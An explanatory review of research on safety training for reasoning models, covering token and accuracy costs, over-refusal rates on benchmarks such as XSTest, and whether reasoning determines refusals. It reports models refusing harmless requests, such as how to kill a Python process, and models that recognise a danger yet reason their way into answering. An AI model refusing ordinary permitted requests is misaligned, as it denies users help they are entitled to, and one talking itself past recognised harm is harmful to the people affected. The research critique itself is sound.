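Developers have good reason to keep safety training examples short. *How Should We Enhance the Safety of Large Reasoning Models* (2025) found that training on long, short or template-based safety reasoning made models about equally safe. The long reasoning mostly added more guesses about the user's intent, which rarely changed the verdict. Leaving out the reasoning altogether worked worse, because it either failed to improve safety or damaged the model's ability to reason.

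### Fewer tokens, and often fewer right answers

Mao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *When Models Outthink Their Safety*, measured both length and accuracy on Qwen3, a family of open models from Alibaba. They used GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions, and AIME 2024, a set of 30 competition mathematics problems. These are the results for the model with 8 billion weights, with its average attack success rate on five safety tests in the last column:

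| Version | GPQA: tokens | GPQA: accuracy | AIME: tokens | AIME: accuracy | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 7,554 | 57.3% | 14,895 | 77.5% | 41.7% |
| SafePath | 4,869 | 55.6% | 11,817 | 67.9% | 24.9% |
| STAR-1 | 3,449 | 57.3% | 12,338 | 71.3% | 16.2% |
| SafeChain | 5,105 | 52.3% | 12,533 | 66.3% | 42.3% |
| Safety Recomposition | 5,213 | 56.8% | 14,473 | 76.3% | 11.5% |
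| Safety Backtrack | 6,540 | 54.3% | 14,882 | 77.5% | 11.5% |

STAR-1 fine-tunes a model on 1,000 selected safety examples, with reasoning written by DeepSeek-R1. *SafeChain* (2025) supplies 40,000 examples with long reasoning from the same family of models. SafePath teaches a model to open its reasoning with "Let's think about safety first" and leaves the rest of the reasoning alone. Mao and colleagues developed the last two methods, Safety Recomposition and Safety Backtrack, which both start from the model's own reasoning. Safety Recomposition rewrites the steps that led to an unsafe answer, while Safety Backtrack keeps those steps and adds a self-check after them.

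With STAR-1, the model used less than half as many tokens on GPQA and was just as accurate, which would cut the wait by about 20 seconds on an idle H100. On AIME, it used only 17 per cent fewer tokens and lost 6 points of accuracy, or 15 of the 240 answers (eight per problem). Results from larger models suggest that the unchanged accuracy on GPQA was luck. With STAR-1, the 14-billion-weight model wrote 51 per cent less on GPQA and lost 7 points, and the 32-billion-weight model wrote 31 per cent less and lost 11.

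On AIME, the number of tokens per correct answer (tokens divided by accuracy) is about 19,200 for the original 8-billion-weight model, 17,300 for STAR-1, 17,400 for SafePath and 18,900 for SafeChain. By this measure, SafePath's saving shrinks from 21 per cent to 9 per cent, and SafeChain's almost disappears. The measure still understates the harm of lower accuracy, because a user who gets a wrong answer may not know to ask again.

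Shorter reasoning doesn't explain all of the lost accuracy. SafeChain left the longest AIME reasoning of the three older methods and the lowest score. On the 32-billion-weight model, it made GPQA answers 8 per cent longer, yet accuracy fell from 65.7 to 54.3 per cent. (The published results list exactly the same GPQA and AIME scores for another method, SafeKey, so one pair may be a copying error.)

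SafePath's effect on length is also hard to explain with the theory that models copy the length of their examples, because SafePath trains only the opening words. The effect may depend more on what a model does after those words. Mao and colleagues had another model count how often the 32-billion-weight model checked its work in its AIME reasoning. The original averaged 2.5 checks per problem, compared with 2.2 after SafePath and 2.1 after STAR-1.

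Refusals could explain part of the drop on GPQA, since refusals are short and some of the biology and chemistry questions sound dangerous. *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (2026) reports that one model's refusals of harmless XSTest questions rose from 1.6 per cent to 41.2 per cent with SafePath and 36.4 per cent with STAR-1. AIME questions give the model nothing to refuse, so it must be thinking less on those.

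Mao and colleagues say their methods barely change how much a model writes, which is true on AIME but not on GPQA. There, the 8-billion-weight model wrote 31 per cent less after Safety Recomposition and 13 per cent less after Safety Backtrack. Its accuracy fell by half a point and 3 points respectively, but with two answers per question, these drops could be due to chance. Safety Backtrack made the largest model's GPQA answers 25 per cent longer, again with slightly lower accuracy.

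R2D, a method that trains models to reason explicitly about safety, did far more damage. When Mao and colleagues tested it on the 8-billion-weight model, AIME accuracy fell from 77.5 to 47.9 per cent.

### Whose reasoning the model learns from

*Safety Tax* (2025) named this loss of reasoning ability. Lee, Park and colleagues (2026) argue in *THINKSAFE* that much of it comes from training a model on another model's reasoning. In their method, the model writes its own training examples. They add an instruction to harmful requests saying that the prompt is harmful and the model should refuse, and they let the model answer harmless requests normally. A safety classifier removes unsafe responses, and the model then trains on the rest without the added instruction.

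On the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, ThinkSafe cut the average of the harmful-answer and over-refusal rates from 19.6 to 4.5 per cent. Average accuracy on four reasoning tests rose from 76.1 to 78.4 per cent, although accuracy on AIME fell from 74.2 to 72.9 per cent, a difference of three answers out of 240. For the smallest model, with 0.6 billion parameters, average accuracy fell by 1 point.

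Using a teacher of similar size didn't prevent the loss. When Lee and colleagues trained a 1.7-billion-weight Qwen3 model on examples from a 1.5-billion-weight DeepSeek model, its reasoning score fell by 22.6 points. They also measured how predictable each set of examples was to the model that would learn from it, using perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model chooses between at each step. For the same Qwen3 model, perplexity was 1.55 on ThinkSafe's examples and 7.35 on STAR-1's.

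When Lee and colleagues removed the reasoning from the refusals but kept it in full in the harmless examples, the 4-billion-parameter model's average accuracy fell from 77.2 to 57.8 per cent. They suggest that switching between thinking and not thinking disrupts what the model has learned. Leaving the reasoning out of refusals is therefore a poor way for developers to save tokens.

In ThinkSafe's training data, responses to harmful requests were shorter than responses to harmless ones for every model, which supports the idea that safety examples tend to be short. But Lee and colleagues report lengths only for the training examples, so they don't show whether the trained models think longer or shorter than before. The data also includes long responses to harmless requests, which could help the model keep its usual length. However, Mao and colleagues preserved length on AIME after training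 on harmful requests alone, so using the model's own reasoning may be enough to preserve it.

Lee and colleagues also tested the older methods on the 8-billion-weight Qwen3 model and found much smaller losses than Mao and colleagues did:

| Method | Change in AIME accuracy: Mao and colleagues | Change in AIME accuracy: Lee and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| SafePath | −9.6 points | +0.4 points |
| STAR-1 | −6.3 points | −1.7 points |
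| SafeChain | −11.3 points | −4.2 points |

One likely reason is that Lee and colleagues used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged, while Mao and colleagues retrained all of the weights. If so, some of the accuracy loss comes from how developers train models on the examples, and they could easily avoid that part.

The two groups disagree even more on GPQA. Lee and colleagues found that every safety-trained version beat the original model, but the original scored only 50.7 per cent in their test, compared with 57.3 per cent in the other group's. Perhaps the original often failed to give its answer in the required format and the training happened to fix this, in which case the gains would be weak evidence of better reasoning.

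### Setting the length directly

Developers can also train a model to think for a chosen number of tokens. *Evaluating the Safety and Skill Reasoning of Large Reasoning Models* (Balaji, Chen and colleagues, 2025) trained two models this way, one with 1.5 billion weights and one with 8 billion. Both already followed length instructions. The study added "Think for n tokens" to each SafeChain prompt, with n chosen at random up to 4,000. Reinforcement learning then rewarded safe answers and penalised the model for missing the target length.

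In a test on 60 jailbreak prompts, which are requests written to get around a model's safety training, safety improved as the token budget grew from 512 to 3,600. At 512 tokens, only 40 per cent of the answers were safe, even after the safety training.

The longer budgets are slow. From the speeds that Balaji and colleagues measured on an Nvidia A100, an older chip than the H100, the reasoning alone would take:

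| Budget | 1.5 billion weights | 8 billion weights |
|---|---|---|
| 512 tokens | 7 s | 16 s |
| 1,024 tokens | 14 s | 33 s |
| 2,048 tokens | 29 s | 66 s |
| 3,600 tokens | 50 s | 116 s |

If an operator chose the largest budget for safety, a user with a simple question would wait almost two minutes for the larger model to answer. The budget also limits ordinary problem-solving. Before the safety training, the smaller model's accuracy on science and law-school admission questions kept rising with longer reasoning, while its AIME score levelled off at about 2,000 tokens.

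Balaji and colleagues tried to recover some of the time by storing each weight in fewer bits, which makes a model faster. At 8 bits instead of 16, safety fell by 3 to 7 per cent. They suggest spending the time saved on longer reasoning, but their example is unconvincing. The smaller model took 19 seconds at 8 bits with 2,048 tokens of reasoning, and about 15 seconds at 16 bits with 1,024 tokens. The 8-bit version was also slightly less safe. At 4 bits and a budget of 512 tokens, the share of safe answers dropped from 40 to 10 per cent.

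More thinking makes a model safer only if the model acts on the dangers it identifies. Mao and colleagues found that switching on reasoning in the original Qwen3 models raised the share of harmful answers, from 35.4 to 41.4 per cent for the 8-billion-weight model. In most of the unsafe cases they analysed, the model identified the danger early in its reasoning and then justified answering anyway.

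### Matching the reasoning to the request

A fixed budget gives a question about canned beans as much thought as an elaborate attack. Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *RAPO*, instead train a model to vary the amount of safety reasoning. They began by measuring how much of a small Qwen3 model's reasoning dealt with safety when it faced harmful prompts of increasing complexity:

| Prompts | Average reasoning | Safety share when the model refused | Safety share when the attack worked | Attack success |
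|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 371 tokens | 55% | 27% | 9% |
| Indirect, such as role-play | 712 tokens | 42% | 19% | 36% |
| Complex, such as coded text | 1,096 tokens | 25% | 6% | 58% |

The model's reasoning was three times as long on the most complex prompts as on the simplest, but little of the extra reasoning was about safety. By a rough calculation, the model wrote about 200 tokens of safety reasoning when refusing a direct request and 270 when refusing a complex one.

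Wei and colleagues explain this with a simple mathematical model. A prompt is the average of one harmful idea and *k* harmless ones that disguise it, so the safety signal falls from δ to δ/(k + 1). Each step of safety reasoning adds η(1 − δ)/(k + 1), where η is the strength of a step. To bring the signal back to δ, the level at which the model refuses, it needs

**t ≥ kδ / (η(1 − δ)) steps**

The safety reasoning required therefore grows in proportion to the amount of disguise. But the calculation assumes that every step correctly identifies the harmful idea, which is the hard part of handling a real attack.

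The measurements are also weaker evidence than they look. Wei and colleagues counted a sentence as safety reasoning if it contained a word such as "harm", "illegal" or "cannot". A model that has already decided to refuse will use these words, so the larger share of safety reasoning may be a result of the refusal rather than its cause.

RAPO teaches the model to open its reasoning with a paragraph about safety. During reinforcement learning, a judge awards 1 point if that paragraph has two to four sentences for a direct request, five to eight for an indirect one, or more than eight for a complex one. A paragraph that is too long or too short earns nothing, and one that strays from safety loses a point. The final answer earns a separate point if the model refuses a harmful request or helps with a harmless one, and loses a point otherwise.

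This limits the delay for simple questions. At 25 tokens per sentence, the question about botulism in canned beans would get 50 to 100 tokens of safety reasoning, which would take up to half a second on an idle H100. But the method matches reasoning to complexity more than to risk. The judge rates long prompts as complex even if they are harmless, so someone who pastes in several paragraphs for proofreading could wait through more than 200 tokens of safety analysis.

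The training only partly controlled the length of the safety paragraphs. After training, the judge still rated 54 per cent of the 8-billion-weight model's safety paragraphs too short and 6.5 per cent too long. Even so, attack success on WildJailbreak, a set of disguised harmful requests, fell from 62.3 to 7.4 per cent. The MMLU-Pro score fell from 63.0 to 60.3 per cent. Wei and colleagues don't report how long the trained models reason in total, so the overall effect on waiting time is unclear.

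### What harmless requests pay

Extra safety reasoning on a harmless request adds delay and computation with almost no benefit, and the simplest way to avoid it is to teach the model when to leave it out. Miao and colleagues trained their models on 10,000 ordinary requests without a block of safety reasoning and 20,000 harmful or disguised ones with it. Responses to ordinary prompts, and to harmless ones that sound dangerous, were almost as long as the original model's. For the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, accuracy on three general tests fell by less than 0.6 points, though these tests are much easier than AIME.

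The same approach works for agents, which are models that carry out tasks with tools such as email or a file system. *Learning When to Act or Refuse* (Agarwal, Siyan and colleagues, 2026) trains an agent to decide at each step whether to write a safety check. The training penalises any step longer than 400 tokens, and the penalty reaches a full point at 800. Safety reasoning stayed below 20 per cent of all tokens, and total token use often fell. One small reasoning model had been getting stuck in endless loops of thought. After training, it completed 85 per cent of harmless tasks, up from 44 per cent.

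*ReasAlign* (2026) trains a model to reason about prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in material the model reads, such as a web page. On AlpacaEval2, a set of ordinary requests, this model used fewer tokens than one with Meta SecAlign, a defence that doesn't use reasoning. The comparison rightly counts only tasks that the models completed. But the difference arose because the Meta SecAlign model wrote excessively long answers, so a comparison with an undefended model would better show how many tokens the reasoning adds.

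The token counts for RECAP, which teaches models to recover from deliberately bad reasoning, have a similar limitation. They compare two models that both had safety training, so they don't show whether either thinks longer than the original model. Peng and colleagues compared a 14-billion-weight model trained with RECAP with the same model after ordinary reinforcement learning on the same prompts. The total length was about the same, but RECAP's reasoning was slightly longer on harmful requests and on harmless ones that sound dangerous, and shorter on mathematics.

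The shorter mathematical reasoning didn't reduce accuracy. RECAP scored 90.0 per cent on MATH-500, a set of competition-style problems, compared with 88.8 per cent for ordinary reinforcement learning and 86.4 per cent for the original model. All three scored 86.7 per cent on AIME. Three-fifths of RECAP's training prompts were mathematics problems, so the model kept practising long reasoning while it learned about safety, whereas STAR-1 trains a model only on 1,000 safety examples.

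## How often does safety reflection end in refusing a harmless request?

Small open models with added safety reflection have refused anywhere from 1 to more than 70 per cent of harmless requests, depending on the model, the method and the prompts. Anthropic reports rates below 2 per cent for its 2026 Claude models on its own tests. Much of that gap probably comes from the choice of prompts, but some methods make a model refuse far too many requests, even ordinary ones.

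### One request, two reflections

Suppose a user asks, "How do I kill a Python process?" A helpful reflection might read, "The user wants to stop a program that has frozen. This is routine and hurts nobody, so I should give the command." The user then gets the answer a fraction of a second later than without the reflection. But the model could also misread the request in an equally short reflection, such as "The user is asking how to kill. Instructions for killing could lead to serious harm, so I should refuse."

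In *Read the Scene, Not the Script*, Wu, Quan and colleagues (2025) distinguish between how dangerous a request sounds and how much harm an answer could do. A model that judges requests by how dangerous they sound refuses the Python question, and it may also help a bank robber who says the bank is in a video game.

One experiment tested whether a prompt about consequences could steer a model towards better judgement than a prompt about safety. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct answered 65.6 per cent of the harmless XSTest questions with no added prompt, 45.7 per cent with the safety prompt and 50.0 per cent with the consequences prompt. The corresponding figures for a Mistral model were 78.6, 59.8 and 64.2 per cent. The consequences prompt thus recovered a little over a fifth of the answers lost to the safety prompt, with little change in how often either model answered plainly harmful requests.

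Some designs don't let the model correct a wrong first judgement. *Reasoning Structure Matters for Safety Alignment of Reasoning Models* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes AltTrain, which trains a model to restate the request, write one sentence judging whether it is harmful, and act on that verdict. If the verdict is "harmful", the model refuses without further reasoning. This takes little computation, an average of 69 tokens per query, but if the model misjudges a harmless request because it contains the word "kill", the user gets a refusal. About 900 of the 1,000 training examples are harmful requests, which could also bias the verdicts towards "harmful".

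### Small open models

*Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* reports a sharp rise in XSTest refusals for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a reasoning model with 7 billion weights. Its refusal rate on harmless questions rose from 1.6 per cent to 41.2 per cent with SafePath and 36.4 per cent with STAR-1. On the full set of 250 harmless questions, that would be a rise from 4 refusals to 103 and 91, respectively.

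Both versions made those refusals but also became safer, with SafePath improving more than STAR-1. When a long text contained a harmful request in plain words, the share of safe responses rose from 72 to 100 per cent with either method. When the request was split into fragments across the text, the share rose from 34 per cent to 82 per cent with SafePath and only 55 per cent with STAR-1.

XSTest questions are designed to sound dangerous. Chen and colleagues instead used ordinary Alpaca instructions, along with harmful StrongREJECT requests, to compare SafeChain, R2D and their own method, PreSafe.

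The paper's published refusal rates for SafeChain on harmful requests seem to be a mistake, because they are identical to SafeChain's attack success rates. For every other method, the two rates add up to 100 per cent. The table below therefore calculates SafeChain's refusal rates on harmful requests by subtracting its attack success rates from 100. Each cell gives the share of harmless requests refused, then the share of harmful requests refused.

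| Model | Original | SafeChain | R2D | PreSafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 4.0% / 34.0% | 9.6% / 54.8% | 38.2% / 83.7% | 11.4% / 94.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 4.4% / 47.1% | 7.8% / 61.2% | 44.8% / 91.9% | 7.0% / 92.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 7.8% / 49.4% | 1.0% / 52.9% | 37.2% / 94.2% | 8.8% / 95.2% |
| Qwen3-4B | 16.8% / 74.0% | 8.6% / 48.4% | 50.0% / 90.6% | 10.4% / 97.1% |
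| Qwen3-8B | 11.8% / 73.6% | 11.0% / 59.3% | 71.8% / 98.5% | 10.8% / 95.5% |
| Skywork-OR1-7B | 9.0% / 33.0% | 1.4% / 51.3% | 37.6% / 84.0% | 13.8% / 93.0% |

With R2D, the models refused an average of 47 per cent of ordinary requests, which is too many for a useful assistant. With PreSafe, they refused 10 per cent, about the same as the original models' 9 per cent, and refused slightly more of the harmful requests than with R2D. Models can therefore catch harmful requests without refusing this many ordinary ones.

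PreSafe trains a model to decide whether to refuse before it starts reasoning. Chen and colleagues noticed that their models were much safer with reasoning switched off. They trained a small classifier to imitate the refusal decisions of a safe model, such as one with its reasoning off. They then trained the reasoning model so that its internal state matches the classifier's output before it writes anything. The trained model, which runs without the classifier, tends to refuse harmful requests immediately and reason normally about the rest.

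The absolute rates are hard to believe, though. If they are right, Qwen3-4B refused 84 of 500 everyday instructions before any of this training. Perhaps the judge counted other responses as refusals, such as asking for a missing document.

Ri and colleagues also tested the SafePath opening and six training methods on the same prompts they used for regular checks. SafeKey trains a model to write a key sentence recognising the danger, and STAIR combines safety reasoning with preference training. R1-Act is an earlier method similar to AltTrain, and In worked on both. The table gives the share of harmless prompts refused.

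| Method | Qwen3-8B | Olmo-3-7B-Think | Phi-4-Reasoning | GPT-OSS-20B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.0% | 21.2% | 38.5% | 44.9% |
| SafePath opening, no training | 13.5% | 49.1% | 71.9% | 48.8% |
| STAR-1 | 45.5% | 49.8% | 45.3% | 14.8% |
| SafeKey | 28.0% | 36.9% | 33.5% | 19.4% |
| R1-Act | 37.8% | 27.7% | 39.2% | 46.7% |
| ThinkSafe | 44.6% | 38.4% | 40.8% | 52.3% |
| RAPO | 35.0% | 49.9% | 53.4% | 67.5% |
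| STAIR | 45.3% | 38.3% | 38.8% | 68.6% |

Every method increased refusals of harmless requests on Qwen and Olmo. The two large improvements came from training GPT-OSS with STAR-1 and SafeKey, but they are misleading because both retrained versions also answered about 71 per cent of the harmful prompts, up from 26.5 per cent. The new training seems to have undone much of the model's existing safety training.

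Inserting a safety sentence affected Qwen3-8B much less than retraining it did. This roughly fits *Light Alignment Improves LLM Safety via Model Self-Reflection with a Single Neuron* (2026), which reports that self-reflection defences produced unstable refusals in models with weak safety training, such as Vicuna, but that defences differed little on Qwen3.

Removing the reflection does not stop models from refusing harmless requests either. Lee and colleagues tested DirectRefusal, which trains a model to refuse harmful requests with little or no reasoning. After this training, the smallest Qwen3 model refused 83.6 per cent of the harmless XSTest questions.

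### Frontier models

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, which came out in September, gives far lower rates. Anthropic tests its models on harmless and harmful requests in 16 sensitive areas and seven languages. It tests each model both through the API with no system prompt and with the instructions the model receives on claude.ai, Anthropic's consumer product.

| Model | Harmless refused, API | Harmless refused, claude.ai | Unsafe answers to harmful requests, API | Unsafe answers to harmful requests, claude.ai |
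|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0% | 0.34% | 5.33% | 0.47% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.09% | 0.47% | 3.66% | 1.46% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.59% | 1.54% | 3.33% | 0.80% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.01% | 0.59% | 3.06% | 0.46% |

The system prompt cut Fable 5.1's unsafe answers by more than 90%, but also made the model refuse about one in 300 sensitive but harmless requests. That looks like a good tradeoff for a consumer product. The refusal rate for everyday requests should be lower, since most of them don't involve sensitive subjects.

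The test counts a request as refused only if the model declines to engage with it, so a partial refusal could pass.

Anthropic's figures don't show clearly whether reasoning raises or lowers over-refusal. In Anthropic's *Claude 4.1 System Card*, Claude Opus 4.1 refused 0.13 per cent of harmless requests in standard mode and 0.04 per cent with extended thinking, but the margins of error are larger than the difference. *Claude Opus 4.5 Model Card, Alignment and Safety*, a commentary on a later card, reports that Opus 4.5 refused 0.23 per cent overall and more with extended thinking, mainly on chemical weapons, cybersecurity and human trafficking. The newer figures don't allow a comparison, because the API rate for Opus 5 combines both modes and Fable 5.1 always thinks before it answers.

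Over-refusal can also be worse in specialised work. Anthropic found that, on cybersecurity tasks in its coding tool, Sonnet 5 refused malicious requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 but also refused more harmless ones.

The rates in the table leave out the separate safeguards that Anthropic runs around its models in production. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, the testing firm Artificial Analysis found that Fable 5 fell back to the older Opus 4.8 on roughly 8 per cent of its benchmark tasks, mostly science questions. Users still get an answer, but from a weaker model. Biology questions may therefore trigger the safeguards far more often than the model itself refuses them.

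OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS-20B, trained with deliberative alignment, refused much more often than Claude in outside tests. It refused 44.9 per cent of the harmless prompts used by Ri and colleagues and 46.2 per cent of those used by Wu and colleagues. But both groups chose prompts that sound dangerous, so these rates can't show that it refuses more than Claude in everyday use.

### Why rates from different tests don't compare

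Three groups tested DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B without any added safety training. It refused 1.6 per cent of the harmless XSTest questions, 4.0 per cent of the Alpaca instructions, and 5.3 per cent of harmless questions that Wu and colleagues had placed in an alarming context. Taken at face value, these rates mean the model refused Alpaca's everyday instructions more often than XSTest questions written to sound dangerous. Some of that gap could be chance, since the model refused only 4 XSTest questions and 20 Alpaca instructions. The groups also used different judges.

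The choice of prompts can also change how a training method is judged. ThinkSafe's average of 4.5 per cent on the 8-billion-weight Qwen3 model combines three harmful-response rates with the refusal rate on XSTest. The model therefore refused at most 18 per cent of the XSTest questions, which would require the other three rates to be zero. After training with the same method, the same model refused 44.6 per cent of the prompts used by Ri and colleagues. Differences in how the two groups ran the training may have contributed, but harder prompts are the more likely explanation. A model that has become more cautious will still answer clearly harmless requests, so the change barely shows on a test full of them.

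The refusal rate reported for a model can change even when the same developer does the testing. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5, from July, reports a refusal rate of 0.49 per cent for Fable 5 on claude.ai, while the September card reports 0.59 per cent. Anthropic attributes such differences to routine updates of its tests. Comparisons are most reliable between models that the same group tested on the same prompts with the same judge.

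### Does the reasoning make the decision?

Two groups of researchers have reached conclusions that seem to conflict about whether a model's reasoning causes it to refuse the Python question. Better reasoning should fix the problem if it does, but the text of the reflection may make little difference if the refusal is determined before the reasoning starts.

Ri and colleagues trained a simple classifier to predict refusals from a model's internal state at the first reasoning token, before any visible reasoning. Given one request that the model went on to refuse and one that it answered, the classifier rated the refused request as the likelier refusal 84 to 95 per cent of the time, depending on the model. A classifier given only the first word did little better than chance.

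This shows that refusals are largely predictable, but not that the reasoning has no effect. Suppose a model has a 98 per cent chance of going one particular way on nine requests in ten, while on the tenth the odds are even and the reasoning decides. A perfect forecaster would still be right 93 per cent of the time. The classifier's accuracy, averaged over refused and answered requests, was 76 to 88 per cent, so the reasoning could still decide some cases.

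They also cut the reasoning off at various points and sampled eight final answers from each. After the first fifth of the reasoning, the answers already agreed almost completely. Disagreement, measured as 4q(1 − q), where q is the share of refusals, averaged less than 0.2. If it were the same in every case, about 5 per cent of answers would differ from the majority. This is good evidence that the last four-fifths of the reasoning rarely changes whether the model refuses, but it doesn't show what happens in the first fifth.

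The third test switched reasoning on and off in the same model. For 70 to 97 per cent of prompts, the majority outcome over 32 answers stayed the same. Where it changed, Qwen3-8B, Olmo and Phi mostly shifted towards answering, even when the request was harmful, while GPT-OSS shifted towards refusing. No model improved on both harmful and harmless requests.

Wu and colleagues' results seem to contradict this. The thinking version of Qwen3-30B refused 57.5 per cent of their alarming but harmless requests, while the standard version refused 38.2 per cent. But the two models were trained separately, so the difference may come from the rest of their training. Comparing them is therefore a less clean test than switching reasoning on and off in one model.

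Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (*Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, 2025) had four models write five pieces of reasoning for each of 1,946 harmful and borderline prompts, then sampled five answers from each piece. In all four models, answers that shared the same reasoning varied much less than answers that didn't. They would have varied equally if the model had fully decided before reasoning, so the reasoning text affects whether a model refuses.

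They then examined 32 prompts per model on which the outcome depended almost entirely on the reasoning. In a distilled DeepSeek model (a small model trained on a larger one's output), the first sentence of the reasoning often determined whether the model complied or refused. On one harmful request, the model complied nearly every time its reasoning opened with "I'm trying to figure out how someone might commit identity theft" and refused every time it opened with "someone is asking me how to commit identity theft." In GPT-OSS-20B, the reasoning determined the outcome more gradually.

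The measurements are compatible. Ri and colleagues averaged over thousands of prompts, most of which a model treats the same way every time, whereas Yamaguchi and colleagues selected prompts on which its response varies. Ri and colleagues' results also allow for an effect in the first fifth of the reasoning, and an opening sentence falls well within that portion.

The disagreement is mostly about interpretation. Ri and colleagues suggest that the reasoning largely justifies a decision already made. That seems too strong for prompts on which the model wavers, but Yamaguchi and colleagues didn't find much careful deliberation in the distilled models either. If two nearly identical opening sentences lead to opposite outcomes, the outcome seems to depend more on chance than on judgement.

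Ri and colleagues also looked for shifts within a model's reasoning from leaning towards refusing to leaning towards answering, or the reverse. Only 15 to 34 per cent of the samples contained one, and 71 to 92 per cent of these shifts had no significant effect on the final answer.

Reasoning matters more when the danger isn't visible at the start. In *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?*, GPT-OSS-20B had to piece together a harmful request from fragments in a long text. It responded safely 7 per cent of the time at low reasoning effort, 60 per cent at medium and 76 per cent at high. It also handled harmless versions of the task correctly 95 to 100 per cent of the time in nearly every setting, so it wasn't refusing every request built from fragments. But the effort levels for the harmless versions aren't clear, so extra effort might still have made the model somewhat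 less helpful.

Both lines of evidence help explain why SafePath causes so many refusals. Its sentence about safety comes at the start of the reasoning, where a few words can change the outcome. A model that continues from a cautious opening will often refuse, whatever the request.

### Changing the wording of refusals

One remedy is to remove stock phrases such as "I'm sorry, but I can't help" from the training examples. In *Refuse without Refusal*, Kim and Kim (2026) trained models on 1,024 ordinary examples and 256 safety examples, changing only how the safety responses were written. In the results for Llama-3.1-8B below, OKTest is another set of harmless questions that sound dangerous, and the last two columns cover harmful requests.

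| Safety responses in training | XSTest answered | OKTest answered | AdvBench answered | MaliciousInstruct answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal, then reason | 39% | 41% | 2% | 2% |
| Refusal only | 48% | 44% | 3% | 2% |
| Reason, then refusal | 60% | 54% | 2% | 4% |
| Reason only | 71% | 60% | 2% | 6% |
| Reason only, naming the requested act | 80% | 72% | 4% | 5% |

The model trained on refusals followed by reasons declined to say how to blow up a balloon, citing potential harm, while the model trained on reasons alone gave instructions. The second model still did not give instructions for blowing up a house, explaining that this is illegal and dangerous.

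Kim and Kim think a stock refusal teaches the model to link alarming words with one fixed opening. An explanation has to address what the person is asking for, particularly if it names the act. This would also account for why moving the refusal from the start of the response to the end helped so much.

The gain came with a small loss of safety. With Mistral-7B, explanations that named the act raised the share of harmless XSTest questions answered from 49 to 83 per cent, but also raised the share of MaliciousInstruct requests answered from 0 to 8 per cent. Resistance to jailbreaks was about the same with reasons alone as with refusals and reasons together. The method adds no reflection at run time, so it doesn't make users wait longer. But these were base models with only light fine-tuning, and a reasoning model that has already learned to refuse may be harder to change.

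### Harmless examples that sound dangerous

Developers can also train a model on more requests like the Python question. Wu and colleagues did this with CS-Chain-4k, a set of 4,000 examples that mixes harmful requests with harmless ones containing alarming language. Each response reasons about the consequences of answering. They compared this set with two others built from the same pool of prompts, one with ordinary safety reasoning and one with no reasoning.

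| Training set | Qwen2.5-7B: XSTest answered | Qwen2.5-7B: harmful answered | Mistral-7B: XSTest answered | Mistral-7B: harmful answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65.6% | 41.0% | 70.7% | 75.8% |
| No reasoning | 68.7% | 19.3% | 41.9% | 6.9% |
| Ordinary safety reasoning | 68.4% | 22.1% | 62.4% | 22.2% |
| Reasoning about consequences | 70.6% | 18.6% | 67.9% | 15.9% |

(The harmful requests come from Sorry-Bench, a set covering many kinds of unsafe request.)

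On Qwen, all three sets made the model both safer and more helpful. On Mistral, all three made it less helpful, and the set with no reasoning did so drastically, even though it used the same alarming but harmless prompts. Such prompts are therefore not enough on their own to preserve helpfulness, and the accompanying reasoning can matter a lot. The advantage of reasoning about consequences is less certain, because Wu and colleagues used a much larger model to write those responses than to write the ordinary safety reasoning.

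### Rewarding helpful answers, and answering in part

RAPO uses reinforcement learning to reward a model for helping with harmless requests. In tests by Ri and colleagues, it still increased refusals of harmless prompts on all four models, by 15 to 29 percentage points.

RECAP made its model slightly more helpful on XSTest than the original. It may have done better than RAPO because it trains the model to recover from overcautious reasoning, but Ri and colleagues didn't include RECAP in their comparison, and XSTest is probably the easier test.

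The remaining approach is to allow partial answers. In 2025, OpenAI introduced a method called safe-completions with GPT-5. It trains a model to give the most helpful answer that stays within the safety policy, and judges the answer itself instead of sorting requests into those to answer and those to refuse. A model that flagged the botulism question as possibly harmful could then explain how to can beans safely and leave out anything about growing the bacterium. If the suspicion was mistaken, the user would lose only part of the answer.

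Partial answers carry risks too, as Anthropic's tests of Fable 5.1 show. The model refused none of the harmless requests through the API, but it did nearly two percentage points worse than Opus 5 on the harmful ones, mostly because of questions about illegal drugs. It tended to refuse the explicit request but then give related practical detail. In one case, it declined to name an injection dose but described how to make an injection safer. Anthropic grades this test strictly and counted many such answers as failures, even when they discouraged drug use.

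## What goes wrong when the answer is shown as it is written?

Streaming shows text almost as soon as the model writes it, but a model that backtracks may delete some of that text seconds later. A service can delay the text, show it immediately and sometimes remove it, or have the model finish correcting itself before the answer begins. With local backtracking, a delay of a second or two hides a typical correction. A reset can delete everything, so the only sure way to hide one is to hold back the whole answer until it is finished.

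Zhang and colleagues wait until the model has finished writing, then discard the text before a reset, which works only if nobody has seen the draft. If the model resets more than once, they keep only what follows the last reset, so no sentence is final until the answer ends. The one-second average delay they measured doesn't include any time spent holding text back.

### Four ways to deliver an answer

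Suppose a model writes a 400-word answer, about 520 tokens, at 50 tokens per second.

| Delivery | What the user sees | Added wait for the first word | Unsafe text that can escape |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hold the whole answer | Nothing, then everything at once | 10 s | None that the model corrects |
| Hold the latest 70 tokens | A stream that starts late and pauses at a correction | 1.4 s | Any part of a deleted passage beyond 70 tokens |
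| Show everything and delete later | A stream that starts at once, with text that sometimes vanishes | None | The whole passage, until the deletion |
| Correct only in 200 tokens of hidden reasoning | A pause, then a normal stream | 4 s | Anything unsafe in the answer itself |

(Unsafe text that the model never notices gets through in all four cases.)

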